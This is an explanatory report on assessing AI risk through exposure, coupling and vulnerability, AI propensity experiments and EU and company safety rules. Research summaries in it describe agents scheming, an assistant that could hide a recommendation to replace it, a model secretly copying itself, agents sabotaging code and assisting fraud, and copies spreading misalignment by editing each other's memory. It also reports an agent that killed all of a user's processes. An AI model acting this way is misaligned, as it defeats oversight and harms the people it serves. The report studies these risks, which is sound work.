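At the first hospital, nurses practise prioritising patients by hand every month. They take over within 15 minutes, and two or three patients arrive before anyone can assess them. The second hospital has a written plan that nobody has ever tried. The staff can't find the forms, newer nurses have never worked without the model, and it takes four hours to get a manual system running. By then 40 patients have arrived. The second hospital is much more vulnerable, but an evaluation of the model would give the same result for both.

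Williams and Yampolskiy recommend a non-AI backup for any system that is hard to correct and can't be taken offline. They also warn that people lose the skill to take over a task as automation does more of it. The first hospital could therefore become more vulnerable every year if it stopped practising, even with the same model and the same number of patients.

The manual system protects against an outage but not against every failure. If the model keeps running but ranks some heart attacks as minor complaints, both hospitals will harm patients until somebody notices. Practice without the model might help the nurses notice sooner, but a hospital would need to test this separately, for example by inserting simulated patients with the wrong priority.

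An assessor could count a fallback as looser coupling instead of lower vulnerability, since Perrow lists alternative methods as one mark of a loosely coupled system. Either choice works if the assessor counts the fallback only once. Counting it under vulnerability has the advantage of separating how quickly the failure reaches the hospital from what happens to the patients when it does.

### Which sectors experts consider most vulnerable

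Researchers can't test an eight-hour outage in every hospital, bank and ministry, so they have asked experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, in a project led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers.

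The experts rated the vulnerability of 14 sectors on a five-point scale. Across most risks, they judged information (which includes telecommunications and data processing), finance and national security to be the most vulnerable. Health care scored high for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI. Hotels and restaurants, agriculture and manufacturing, and the arts scored lower. Among groups of people and organisations, the experts rated AI users and members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks. They rated companies that supply computing power and data as minimally vulnerable to most of them.

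Saeri and colleagues defined vulnerability as exposure plus sensitivity. Exposure was the extent to which people, operations and assets interact with AI or depend on it, and sensitivity was how much harm they would suffer if the hazard occurred. Combining the two makes the ratings harder to use, because a sector that depends heavily on AI but has good backups could get the same score as one that rarely uses AI but would be badly harmed if it failed. Separate ratings would show that the first sector might need to reduce its dependence and the second might need a fallback.

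The sectors are also broad. The study's summary page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, puts utilities in the same category as shops, transport and warehousing, so the study can't show how vulnerable the experts consider the power grid.

Expert judgement is useful for deciding where to look first. The experts agreed most about the extremes, so the high ratings for finance and national security are better supported than the order of the sectors in the middle. They also gave reasons that others can check, for example that AI is "deeply embedded in critical decision-making" in the most vulnerable sectors. But their ratings can't establish how many banks use a given model or how long a hospital could manage without it. Saeri and colleagues describe disagreement about vulnerability as largely a factual matter that better evidence could settle.

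Experts can agree and still be wrong, because people who read the same research can make the same mistake. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than other AI experts, and 79% of them came from Europe or North America. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues report that the bank didn't influence the results.

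### What the data on dependence show

Britain's financial regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, published the fourth edition of their survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the *Financial Times*, adds that three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. It also reports that only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' AI systems in depth, and that 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about security.

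凤凰网 reports that 80% of the firms had deployed AI agents but only 2% allowed them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than a tenth expected agents to carry out trades within a year. But a bank can depend on a model that has no authority to act, if its staff can't approve loans or detect fraud without it. An assessment based on permissions alone would miss this dependence.

Supply was already concentrated in 2024. CMS's *BoE/FCA*, a law firm's summary of that year's edition, reports that the top three suppliers made up 73% of the cloud providers and 44% of the model providers that firms named. The rise from 73% to 79% may be real, but the two figures may measure slightly different things. About 100 firms completed the whole 2026 survey, and their answers were self-reported. Such percentages also measure coupling poorly if they give a small insurer's contract the same weight as one held by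 a bank that processes payments for half the country.

Regulators elsewhere often know less. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, drew on a survey of financial authorities in 19 jurisdictions for *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) and found that their monitoring was still at an early stage. Authorities had trouble judging how critical an AI service was, and few collected data on whether AI was making firms' market behaviour more alike. The board also found that financial firms seemed to make limited use of generative AI for critical functions, which suggests there was still time to record dependence before it grew.

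Some authorities keep inventories of how financial firms use AI. A register of dependence would need more detail, listing for each critical function the model and version, the supplier, the cloud service the model runs on, how long the organisation could operate without the model, and when staff last tested the fallback. Neither the British survey nor the MIT study is such a register, and the MIT ratings for health care and government are opinions about vulnerability rather than counts of use. Hospitals and power companies could fill in most of the entries themselves, but they might need their suppliers to identify the model and version, because an organisation that buys a finished product may not know which model it uses.

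## How the setting of use changes a model's propensities

Two hospitals that use the same model may give it different instructions. One might tell it to flag any patient it is unsure about, and the other to keep the queue moving. If the model then ranks a larger share of heart attacks as minor complaints at the second hospital, its propensity to fail differs between the two. Multiplying a single measured failure rate by the number of patients would then give the wrong number of expected failures for at least one hospital.

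That shortcut works only if a model's propensities are about the same wherever people use it. Experiments published in 2026 show that they often differ, by amounts that depend on the behaviour and the setting.

### How far instructions can move a propensity

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* offers a way to put a number on a propensity and see how instructions change it. The method starts from a standard formula in educational testing for the chance that someone answers a question correctly:

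P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the person's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. Because a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak, the new formula has a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

The range from *l* to *u* is the "ideal band". The researchers set *A* so that success is certain in the middle of the band, and they raise *a* for narrow bands to keep the chance of success at the limits close to one half. For a band from −1 to +1 and a starting value of 1 for *a*, a system at 0 always succeeds, one at +1 succeeds 57% of the time, and one at +2 succeeds 7% of the time.

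The width of the band depends on the question. Suppose a system that prefers red things has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. Researchers can therefore estimate θ by finding the value that best explains the system's right and wrong answers.

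The researchers wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions for each of four propensities: favouring red over blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. The questions were easy, so that a wrong answer would reflect a propensity rather than a lack of skill. They then tested 12 models with no special instructions and with seven system prompts (instructions that an operator gives a model before the user's first message). The prompts ranged from −3, an extreme bias in one direction, to +3, an extreme bias in the other.

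The models mostly followed prompts that told them how strongly to show a propensity. For most pairs of model and propensity, the correlation between the level in the prompt and the measured level was at least 0.9. Exceptions included GPT-4o, whose correlation for sociability was only 0.60. The models also differed without any instructions. Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for risk aversion, near the reckless end of the scale, while a small DeepSeek model scored +1.10.

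A score from one prompt therefore describes a model under that prompt, and an operator can change the score with a few sentences. The experiment shows how far instructions can move a propensity, but ordinary instructions may move it much less, because few operators would tell a model to be as reckless as possible.

The researchers also tested whether propensities help to predict a model's success on six existing benchmarks. They rated how much each question depended on certain propensities and added these ratings to a predictor that already used the question's capability demands. On benchmarks that were new to the predictor, its accuracy score rose by only 0.019, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On new questions from familiar benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance. The researchers expect propensities to matter more for agents that work on long tasks,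 but they didn't test this.

### Which features of a setting matter

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute studied simulated workplaces in which a model could act against people's wishes. In one, an assistant chooses which messages a chief executive sees and can hide a recommendation to stop using the assistant. The researchers varied 12 features across 11 such environments, including whether the model had a stated goal, whether it expected a human to review its actions, and the date. They collected more than 600,000 responses from 23 models.

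They measured each feature's effect on the odds of unsanctioned behaviour, meaning the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, or a rate of 33% to 50%. The largest effects came from four features:

- giving the model a goal
- creating a conflict between the model's goals and people's
- telling the model not to do things that humans would disapprove of
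- telling the model to act independently or to consult people

Operators control most features of the setting when they write a system prompt, so the same model may be much more dangerous in one operator's deployment than in another's.

Järviniemi and colleagues focused on relative effects because the absolute rates in such experiments are hard to interpret. Their first versions of the tests usually produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so they adjusted the environments until some appeared. The final rates therefore partly reflect how much effort they put into those adjustments.

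Such adjustments can also distort comparisons. Suppose researchers write a scenario in which a model faces replacement and revise it until the model misbehaves. They then remove the threat, and the model misbehaves less often. The threat may have caused the misbehaviour, or the difference may have arisen only because the researchers tuned the scenario with the threat in place. Järviniemi and colleagues call this problem "circular analysis" and reduced it by testing their adjustments on randomly chosen models and combinations of features.

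Risk assessment also needs absolute rates, which might come from combining methods. If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 tasks in a simulation based on real conversations, and an experiment shows that a certain instruction doubles the odds, an assessor could estimate a rate of two in 100,000 for customers who use that instruction. This assumes that the instruction has the same effect in a real workplace as in an artificial one, and that the effect doesn't depend on the other features. Testing every combination is impractical because the values Järviniemi and colleagues chose for their 12 features can combine in more than seven million ways.

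Some propensities seem to depend heavily on the setting. In *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues looked for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want. They varied agents' instructions, tools and oversight in four realistic settings. According to Elstner, scheming was close to zero under ordinary conditions, but prompts designed to make agents more goal-directed could raise it to high levels. In one case, removing a single tool cut the rate from 59% to 7%, so tools can change what an agent tries to do as well as what it can affect.

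Elstner also reports that prompts taken from real agent products rarely caused scheming, which is reassuring about typical use. But increasing oversight sometimes made scheming more common, so assessors shouldn't assume that all supervision improves an agent's behaviour. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) likewise found that giving agents an explicit long-term goal greatly increased covert misbehaviour. Their absolute rates are inflated, however, because they kept only scenarios in which at least one model had misbehaved.

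### Do questionnaire answers predict what agents do?

Many safety tests resemble personality questionnaires. The tester describes a situation and asks the model what it would do, often with a list of answers to choose from. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that the answers are a poor guide to how an agent built on the same model will behave.

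A questionnaire can measure a broad propensity such as safety only if two assumptions hold. The model's answers must predict its behaviour inside a scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent, and its behaviour must also be similar across the situations it will encounter. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on the scaffold, and they point to four differences between answering a questionnaire and working as an agent:

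| | In a questionnaire | In an agent's work | Some of their evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A short description that highlights the moral choice | Emails, files and messages, with the important facts scattered among them | Trivial changes in wording can change a model's answers |
| Outputs | Usually one of a few listed answers | Any sequence of actions that the agent's tools allow | A model with tools got 27.3% on a set of questions involving time, and a similar model without tools got 3.9% |
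| Interaction | Usually a single reply | Many steps, each affected by the results of earlier ones | Attackers who escalated their requests gradually succeeded 56% of the time against GPT-4 |
| Internal processing | No memory of earlier sessions and little help with planning | Stored memories and prompts to make plans | A planning scaffold raised success on a number puzzle from about 7% to 74% |

For example, a questionnaire might tell a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow, then ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in deployment might find the same news in an email about an upgrade, among unrelated messages and documents. Nobody would mention copying, so the agent might never consider it. Or it might take a series of steps that each look harmless and that no questionnaire would list as an option.

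Much of the evidence in the table is about capability or deliberate attacks. A scaffold that helps a model solve number puzzles doesn't necessarily make it less honest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite more direct evidence, including studies in which models usually refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried out the same requests as agents. Even if every model misbehaved ten times as often as its questionnaire answers suggested, evaluators could still use the answers to identify the safest model. But multiplying the suggested rates by exposure would underestimate the risk tenfold.

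Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and that the matter is "a yet open empirical question". They also accept that a well-designed questionnaire may be a valid test of some narrow risks in chat.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on questions from four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 responses. Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by less than one percentage point. One had the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and the other had several agents work on each question.

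The remaining scaffold, map-reduce, split each question into parts for separate copies of the model to answer, and lowered the average score by 7.3 points. It often left out the multiple-choice options when it split a question, so the copies were no longer answering the same question. Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a question could by itself shift scores by about 5 to 20 points, though the two versions were also scored differently.

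Individual models varied widely around these averages. On questions about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so no single correction factor would work for both. Gringras concludes that developers need to test each configuration. This supports part of the questionnaire critique, but the small average effects of the other two scaffolds count against a sweeping version of it. Because the scaffolded models were still answering benchmark questions, the experiment doesn't show whether their answers would predict what they'd do with access to someone's email.

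To find that out, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young recommend giving agents genuine opportunities to misbehave in realistic test environments. They also suggest trying each test on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a known bad tendency. If a test for deception can't detect a model trained to deceive, a good result on it shouldn't reassure anyone. Researchers already run some tests that give agents opportunities to misbehave. For example, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in experimental scenarios. Like red-teaming, such case studies don't estimate how often a failure happens in ordinary use.

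### Strange settings are part of real use

Real deployments can be strange, like the agent test scenarios that critics often call contrived. Those scenarios may put the model under extreme pressure or give it a goal that obviously conflicts with its instructions. In real use, some programmers run a coding agent in a loop that repeats the same instructions until the work passes every test, often overnight with nobody watching. Others fill their prompts with urgent warnings in capital letters. A software fault can leave an agent repeating itself while it still has access to its tools, and an agent that isn't given the current date may treat real events as fiction.

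Anthropic reported one mishap from ordinary internal use of Claude Opus 4.6. The model treated a process it had started as broken and stopped every process belonging to the user instead of just that one. Ordinary use seems more likely to lead to accidents like this than to scheming, which fits Elstner's finding about prompts from real products.

Unusual settings can cause a large share of an agent's failures even if they are rare. Suppose 1% of an agent's tasks take place in settings where it fails 100 times as often as usual. Those tasks would cause about half of its failures, and an evaluator who tested only tidy, well-supervised settings would miss them. Evaluators therefore need to know how often people use an agent in unusual settings before they dismiss a test of such a setting as unrealistic.

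### Misalignment that spreads after release

Even a test that covered every setting would measure a model's propensities only at the time of the test. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a model could start with mostly harmless goals and develop dangerous ones during deployment.

The argument begins with a rare event in which one running copy of a model adopts an ambitious harmful goal, perhaps because someone has given it an unusually ambitious task. If the goal is long-term, the copy has a reason to recruit other copies, because together they could achieve more. It might leave messages in shared code or on the internet, or break into its developer's systems and change other copies' instructions or memory files. Misalignment could also spread without any plan if copies imitate behaviour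 they encounter in text.

Pre-release tests could miss this because the initial change may be very rare and happen only with real tasks and real access. Redwood Research adds that the model wouldn't need to fool its testers, because it would have nothing to hide when they tested it. This route to misalignment could therefore require less skill than deceiving people throughout training and testing.

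The usual way of estimating risk would be undermined if misbehavior spread between copies of a model. Suppose ten copies a day go wrong independently, and each copy that goes wrong causes an average of *k* others to do so. If *k* is 0.5, each day's ten lead to a total of 20 copies going wrong. If *k* is 0.9, the total is 100. If *k* is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until somebody intervenes or there are no more copies to affect. The value of *k* depends largely on exposure, such as how many copies share a memory or can edit each other's instructions, so the problem could keep growing at one company but not at another, even if both started with the same model and the same measured propensity.

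The main precedent is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. This is evidence that a strange trait can spread during deployment, but weaker evidence that a dangerous plan could, because Grok's behaviour was obvious to everyone, whereas a copy with a harmful plan would need to avoid notice. Redwood Research judged deliberate spread "quite unlikely" for the models available at the time because they were too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning, but it expected these limitations to disappear as models improved.

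If a developer's earlier models never spread misalignment, that is reasonable evidence that the next one probably won't either, as long as the new model and its access are similar to the old ones. The evidence is much weaker if the new model is better at hacking and planning, because earlier models may have lacked the ability to succeed or an opportunity worth taking. A developer could address this by repeating its alignment tests during deployment, particularly on copies that have long memories or read each other's work.

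### Adding up the risk of each setting

If a model's rate of harmful behaviour differs between settings, an assessor can calculate the risk of each setting separately and add the results:

risk = Σ nᵢ × pᵢ × hᵢ

Here *n* is the number of tasks in a setting, *p* is the rate of harmful events per task, and *h* is the average harm per event. Suppose people use a model for a million chats and 10,000 agent tasks:

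| Setting | Tasks | Rate | Harm per event | Expected events | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,010,000 | | | 11 | 1,001 |

The agent tasks are only 1% of the total but cause 99.9% of the expected harm. Doubling the number of chats would raise the expected harm from 1,001 to 1,002, while doubling the number of agent tasks would raise it to 2,001.

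Now suppose the assessor uses averages instead. There are 11 expected events in 1,010,000 tasks, so the average rate is about 1 in 92,000. A harmful event would do 1 unit of harm in most tasks and 100 in a few, which averages about 1.98 across all the tasks. Multiplying the number of tasks by the average rate and the average harm gives

1,010,000 × 0.0000109 × 1.98 ≈ 22

which is about 45 times too low. The calculation treats the 11 events as if they were spread evenly over all the tasks, when ten of them happen where each does 100 times as much damage.

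The averages would give the right answer if either the failure rate or the harm per failure were the same in both settings. Here they underestimate the risk because agents fail more often where failures are more harmful. The missing 979 units equal the number of tasks multiplied by the covariance between rate and harm. If agents failed less often where failures were more harmful, perhaps because operators were more careful there, the averages would overestimate the risk.

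Relying on a chat test alone would be even worse. If an assessor applied the chat rate of one in a million to the agent tasks, the expected harm would be 1 from chats and 1 from agents. Even if the assessor had counted every task and estimated every harm correctly, the total of 2 would be about 500 times too low because the propensity for agent tasks was measured in the wrong setting.

An assessor can't list every possible setting and doesn't need to, because two groups of chats with the same rate and the same harm can count as one setting. The most important divisions are those where both change, such as between an agent that drafts payments and one that sends them. It also makes sense to include an "other" category for untested settings, as Kaplan and Garrick proposed for unlisted accidents.

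The sum has limits even with good data. It assumes harms add up, which they don't when ten hospitals fail together. The rates can also change over time, especially if misalignment spreads. Because the sum is an average, an assessor should report the worst plausible events separately.

### Evaluating a model where people will use it

Researchers called for testing AI in context before today's agents existed. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed evaluating AI at three levels: the system's capabilities, people's interactions with it, and its effects on society. They drew on safety engineering's shift from testing separate components to studying whole systems.

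Weidinger and colleagues used misinformation as an example. A capability test can measure how often a system makes false statements. Whether those statements mislead anyone depends on who is using the system, for what purpose, and whether the product labels its output as AI-generated, so evaluators need to study users too. The wider damage depends on factors such as the strength of fact-checking institutions. In the sum, the capability test helps estimate *p*, and studying users and institutions helps estimate *h*. The framework describes the kinds of evidence to look for, but each organisation still has to decide what to measure.

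Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, describe a process for making that decision. An organisation first gathers information about the AI system, the people who will use it or be affected by it, and the rules and pressures they work under. It then interviews those people, turns their concerns into observable outcomes, and works out how the system might cause each one. It records the results in a short document called a Context Brief, which helps it choose tests and make decisions such as whether to start a pilot.

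In one example, a railway company wants AI to rank applicants for jobs as rail operations controllers, and managers worry that staff will rely on the tool too much. The Context Brief explains that this could happen because recruiters are short of time and tend to trust the top-ranked candidates, though the ranking may overlook skill at handling disruption. It then lists what the company needs to find out, including how often recruiters override the ranking and whether anyone records the overrides, neither of which a test of the ranking model alone would show.

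The process requires staff who understand both measurement and the organisation, and it depends on internal documents that are often incomplete or out of date. AI can summarise the documents, but learning about informal shortcuts usually requires talking to employees. The railway company is hypothetical, and Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to try the process in real deployments. There is no evidence yet that organisations that write a Context Brief make better decisions than those that only run a small pilot.

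Context specification is part of the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), a project at Virginia State University. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes FRAME's plan to observe thousands of people using commercial AI systems for realistic tasks. Participants would report how they used the AI's answers, when they worked around them and when they gave up. Scripted chatbot sessions would cover the same scenarios so that researchers could compare real use with ideal conditions.

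FRAME would publish the results as six groups of measures:

- how much people use a system, and which people
- how they use it, including errors and extra work
- how well it works for different groups
- early signs of harm
- its value to organisations
- its longer-term effects on culture and communities

The first group overlaps with reach. The second and fourth could show what people do with a harmful answer, which helps estimate *h*.

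Large panels are expensive, so FRAME would run them centrally and charge organisations for tailored studies. Schwartz and Waters write that sponsors will have no control over methods or publication. To protect participants and keep companies' data private, the studies would use simulated tasks, so participants might be more or less careful than employees with a real deadline. Schwartz and Waters report no trial results and haven't yet specified exact formulas for the measures.

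Even a successful panel couldn't measure every rate in the sum. By the rule of three, 3,000 sessions might be just enough to reveal the agent's failures in the example above, but would be far too few to reveal the chat failure. Panels are better for learning how people react to mistakes, while large simulations and records of real use are better for counting rare ones. The railway company could start more cheaply by recording every time a recruiter overrides the ranking.

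## What the law and company safety frameworks ask developers to assess

The EU AI Act, a California law and developers' own published policies specify what developers of the most advanced AI models must assess. These rules often mention exposure, but they seldom require developers to measure it, and high exposure rarely triggers any action by itself.

### How the EU AI Act singles out the riskiest models

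The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 3*. Exposure affects both, but the definition doesn't separate it from the other causes. The Act then places stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which has to meet three conditions:

- It is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.
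- It has a significant impact on the EU market, due either to the models' reach or to their actual or foreseeable effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the companies that build products on a model.

The definition requires high capability but not wide reach, which is only one of two ways to meet the second condition. Read literally, it excludes a weak chatbot with a billion users, because the harm that chatbot does isn't specific to advanced capabilities.

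The EU AI Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but can't override its articles, give reach more weight. Under *Recital 111*, a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has either high-impact capabilities or a significant market impact due to its reach. *Recital 110* adds that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and that its autonomy and access to tools also influence them. It also mentions a form of coupling, a chain reaction that could affect an entire city.

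The European Commission's text of *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to July 2026, sets out two routes to classification. A model can qualify by having high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent "capabilities or an impact". A widely used but less capable model might qualify through its impact, although its developer could argue that Article 3 still requires advanced capabilities.

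The training threshold doesn't depend on exposure. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations is above it even if it is sold to only 50 customers, and one trained with 5 × 10²⁴ is below it even if 50 million people use it. A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities don't create a systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Having few customers therefore seems unlikely to be enough to rebut it.

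Exposure matters more when the Commission itself designates a model. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists the criteria it must consider. Most cover features of the model such as its size, training data and benchmark results, but the list also includes its autonomy, its tools and its number of registered end-users. The annex sets only one numerical threshold. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the market due to its reach if its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU.

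The European Commission still has to weigh reach alongside the other criteria, so having 10,000 business users doesn't create a presumption of systemic risk. A model with fewer business users can also be designated. In an online answer about AI agents, the Commission explains that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

The business-user threshold is easy to check, since developers can count their registered customers, but it is a crude measure of reach. A model available to 10,000 hairdressers would meet the threshold even if few of them used it. A company that processes payments for 40 banks would count as one business user, although its failure could affect millions of people. A business that downloads a model's weights from a public website may never register with the developer.

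### What the Code of Practice lists as sources of risk

The detailed instructions for assessing systemic risk are in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission. The Future of Life Institute reproduces the chapter online. Signing the Code is voluntary, and signatories can use it to comply with the Act. The chapter's lead drafters assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the training threshold and suggested exploring thresholds based on other factors, such as capabilities.

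Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, taking into account the sources of each risk. The Code lists possible sources in three groups: 14 capabilities, such as offensive hacking and long-term planning; 10 propensities, such as discriminatory bias and a tendency to collude with other AI systems; and 13 "affordances and other systemic risk sources".

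The list of affordances and other sources contains most of the elements of exposure, along with vulnerability:

| Element | Entries in the Code |
|---|---|
| Affordances | Access to tools, computing power and physical systems, including critical infrastructure; the level of human oversight |
| Reach | The number of business users and end-users, including people who use the model through another company's product; release and distribution strategies |
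| Coupling | Interactions with other AI models and systems |
| Vulnerability | The vulnerability of the social or ecological environment that the model could affect |

The Code lists the ability to use tools as a capability and access to tools as an affordance, a distinction Sharkey and colleagues also make.

The list gives coupling the least attention. It has no entry for how many organisations depend on the same model, so a developer could complete the list without noticing that ten hospitals using that model would fail together. The list also uses "vulnerability" to mean both the fragility of a model's surroundings and the model's own weakness to theft or to people removing its guardrails.

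Another appendix describes features that help identify a systemic risk. A risk is "reach-dependent" if it increases with the model's reach. It may also develop quickly, set off other risks, be hard to reverse, or be "asymmetric" (a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm). These features can help an assessor decide when user numbers are informative. Ten times as many users might mean ten times as much bad medical advice, but user numbers are less useful for assessing the risk of a biological attack, which could require only one capable and determined user.

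### Considering exposure is not the same as measuring it

Signatories must consider these sources when they identify risks, but the Code doesn't require them to quantify each one. They must then estimate the probability and severity of harm from each risk. The estimate can be a percentage and a sum in euros, or a word such as "moderate".

The Code allows developers to express risk estimates in words or numbers. A developer with 60,000 business users and 300 million end-users could write that its reach is very wide and that the risk of harmful manipulation is moderate, without using either figure in a calculation. Another developer could estimate how many people its model might manipulate in a year and how much harm this would do. But the Code also requires "at least state-of-the-art" methods, so a verbal estimate might stop being sufficient if better methods became established.

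The Code is stricter about capability. For each systemic risk, signatories normally define tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. These tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities, though signatories may add propensities, risk estimates or other measures. In the final decision, they must take into account everything they learned about exposure, but the Code doesn't specify how much weight to give it.

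Other parts of the Code require concrete information about deployment. Evaluators must test a model with scaffolding and tools equivalent to those it will probably have when deployed. Before release, the developer must send the EU's AI Office a report that describes how people have used the model and are expected to use it, including any use in developing or overseeing other models. The report must also explain the developer's assumptions about how other companies will build the model into their products.

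The developer must update the report if a change seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. Examples include access to additional tools and material changes in how people use the model. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the changed version. These requirements are close to Sharkey and colleagues' proposal to audit changes in affordances, and they too can miss permissions that customers grant without telling the developer.

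A large increase in users could also fail to trigger a reassessment. Developers of the most capable models normally update their reports every six months, but they can skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed. The Code lists user numbers under "affordances and other systemic risk sources" without specifying which of the two they are, so it is unclear whether a jump from 1 million to 500 million users counts as a change in affordances.

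A similar problem affects the exemption from evaluation by outside experts for "similarly safe or safer" models. To qualify, a model must score no higher than an accepted reference model on relevant benchmarks. There must also be no materially different risk scenario and no known difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. The listed comparisons don't include user numbers. If a company made such a model the default assistant on every new phone, the exemption would depend on whether the company considered that change reasonable grounds to believe the risk had increased.

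The Code also requires developers to report serious incidents involving their models. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days to report a death. They must describe the harm and who suffered it, but they don't have to state how many tasks the model performed over the same period, so the AI Office would have to get that number elsewhere to calculate an incident rate.

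### What company policies have in common

Many developers also have frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most advanced models. METR, the evaluation group formerly called ARC Evals, compared twelve of them in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025):

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 |
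| Accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to bring out a model's full capabilities in tests | 7 |

Most of the company safety policies in METR's December 2025 comparison define thresholds for what a model can do. None of the nine elements METR compared is a measure of how many people or systems a model can affect. METR chose those elements, so some policies may consider exposure even though the comparison doesn't list it. NVIDIA's risk categories, for instance, depend on a model's intended use and autonomy as well as its capabilities. Some of the policies have changed since the comparison.

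California's Senate Bill 53 also focuses on capabilities. As METR quotes it, the law requires large developers to publish how they set thresholds for judging whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". A developer could meet this requirement by measuring capabilities carefully, without considering how many people use its models.

This focus comes from the policies' original purpose. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, explains that the policies were supposed to force companies to act quickly. A company that had declared a model with certain capabilities unsafe without certain protections would have a strong reason to build those protections before it built the model. A capability threshold suits this purpose because a company can set one years in advance, before it knows how many customers it will have.

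### What triggers safeguards at three companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each category has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model reaches "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of severe harm through an entirely new route, and OpenAI must then also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

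Under the High threshold, it matters whether a model is deployed but not how widely, so a model with 1,000 customers is treated the same as one with a billion. Under part of the Critical threshold for biology, a model qualifies if it can be connected to laboratory equipment and make a dangerous agent without human help, even if nobody has connected it.

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices fit the EU Code and California's law. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, which remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach, the new document depends on the training thresholds in those laws.

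Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also starts from capabilities. Version 3.0, the version METR compared, defines a Critical Capability Level as a point at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set each level, the company identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum capabilities required. For weapons, the level depends on how much additional harm is expected from the model helping people with low to medium resources.

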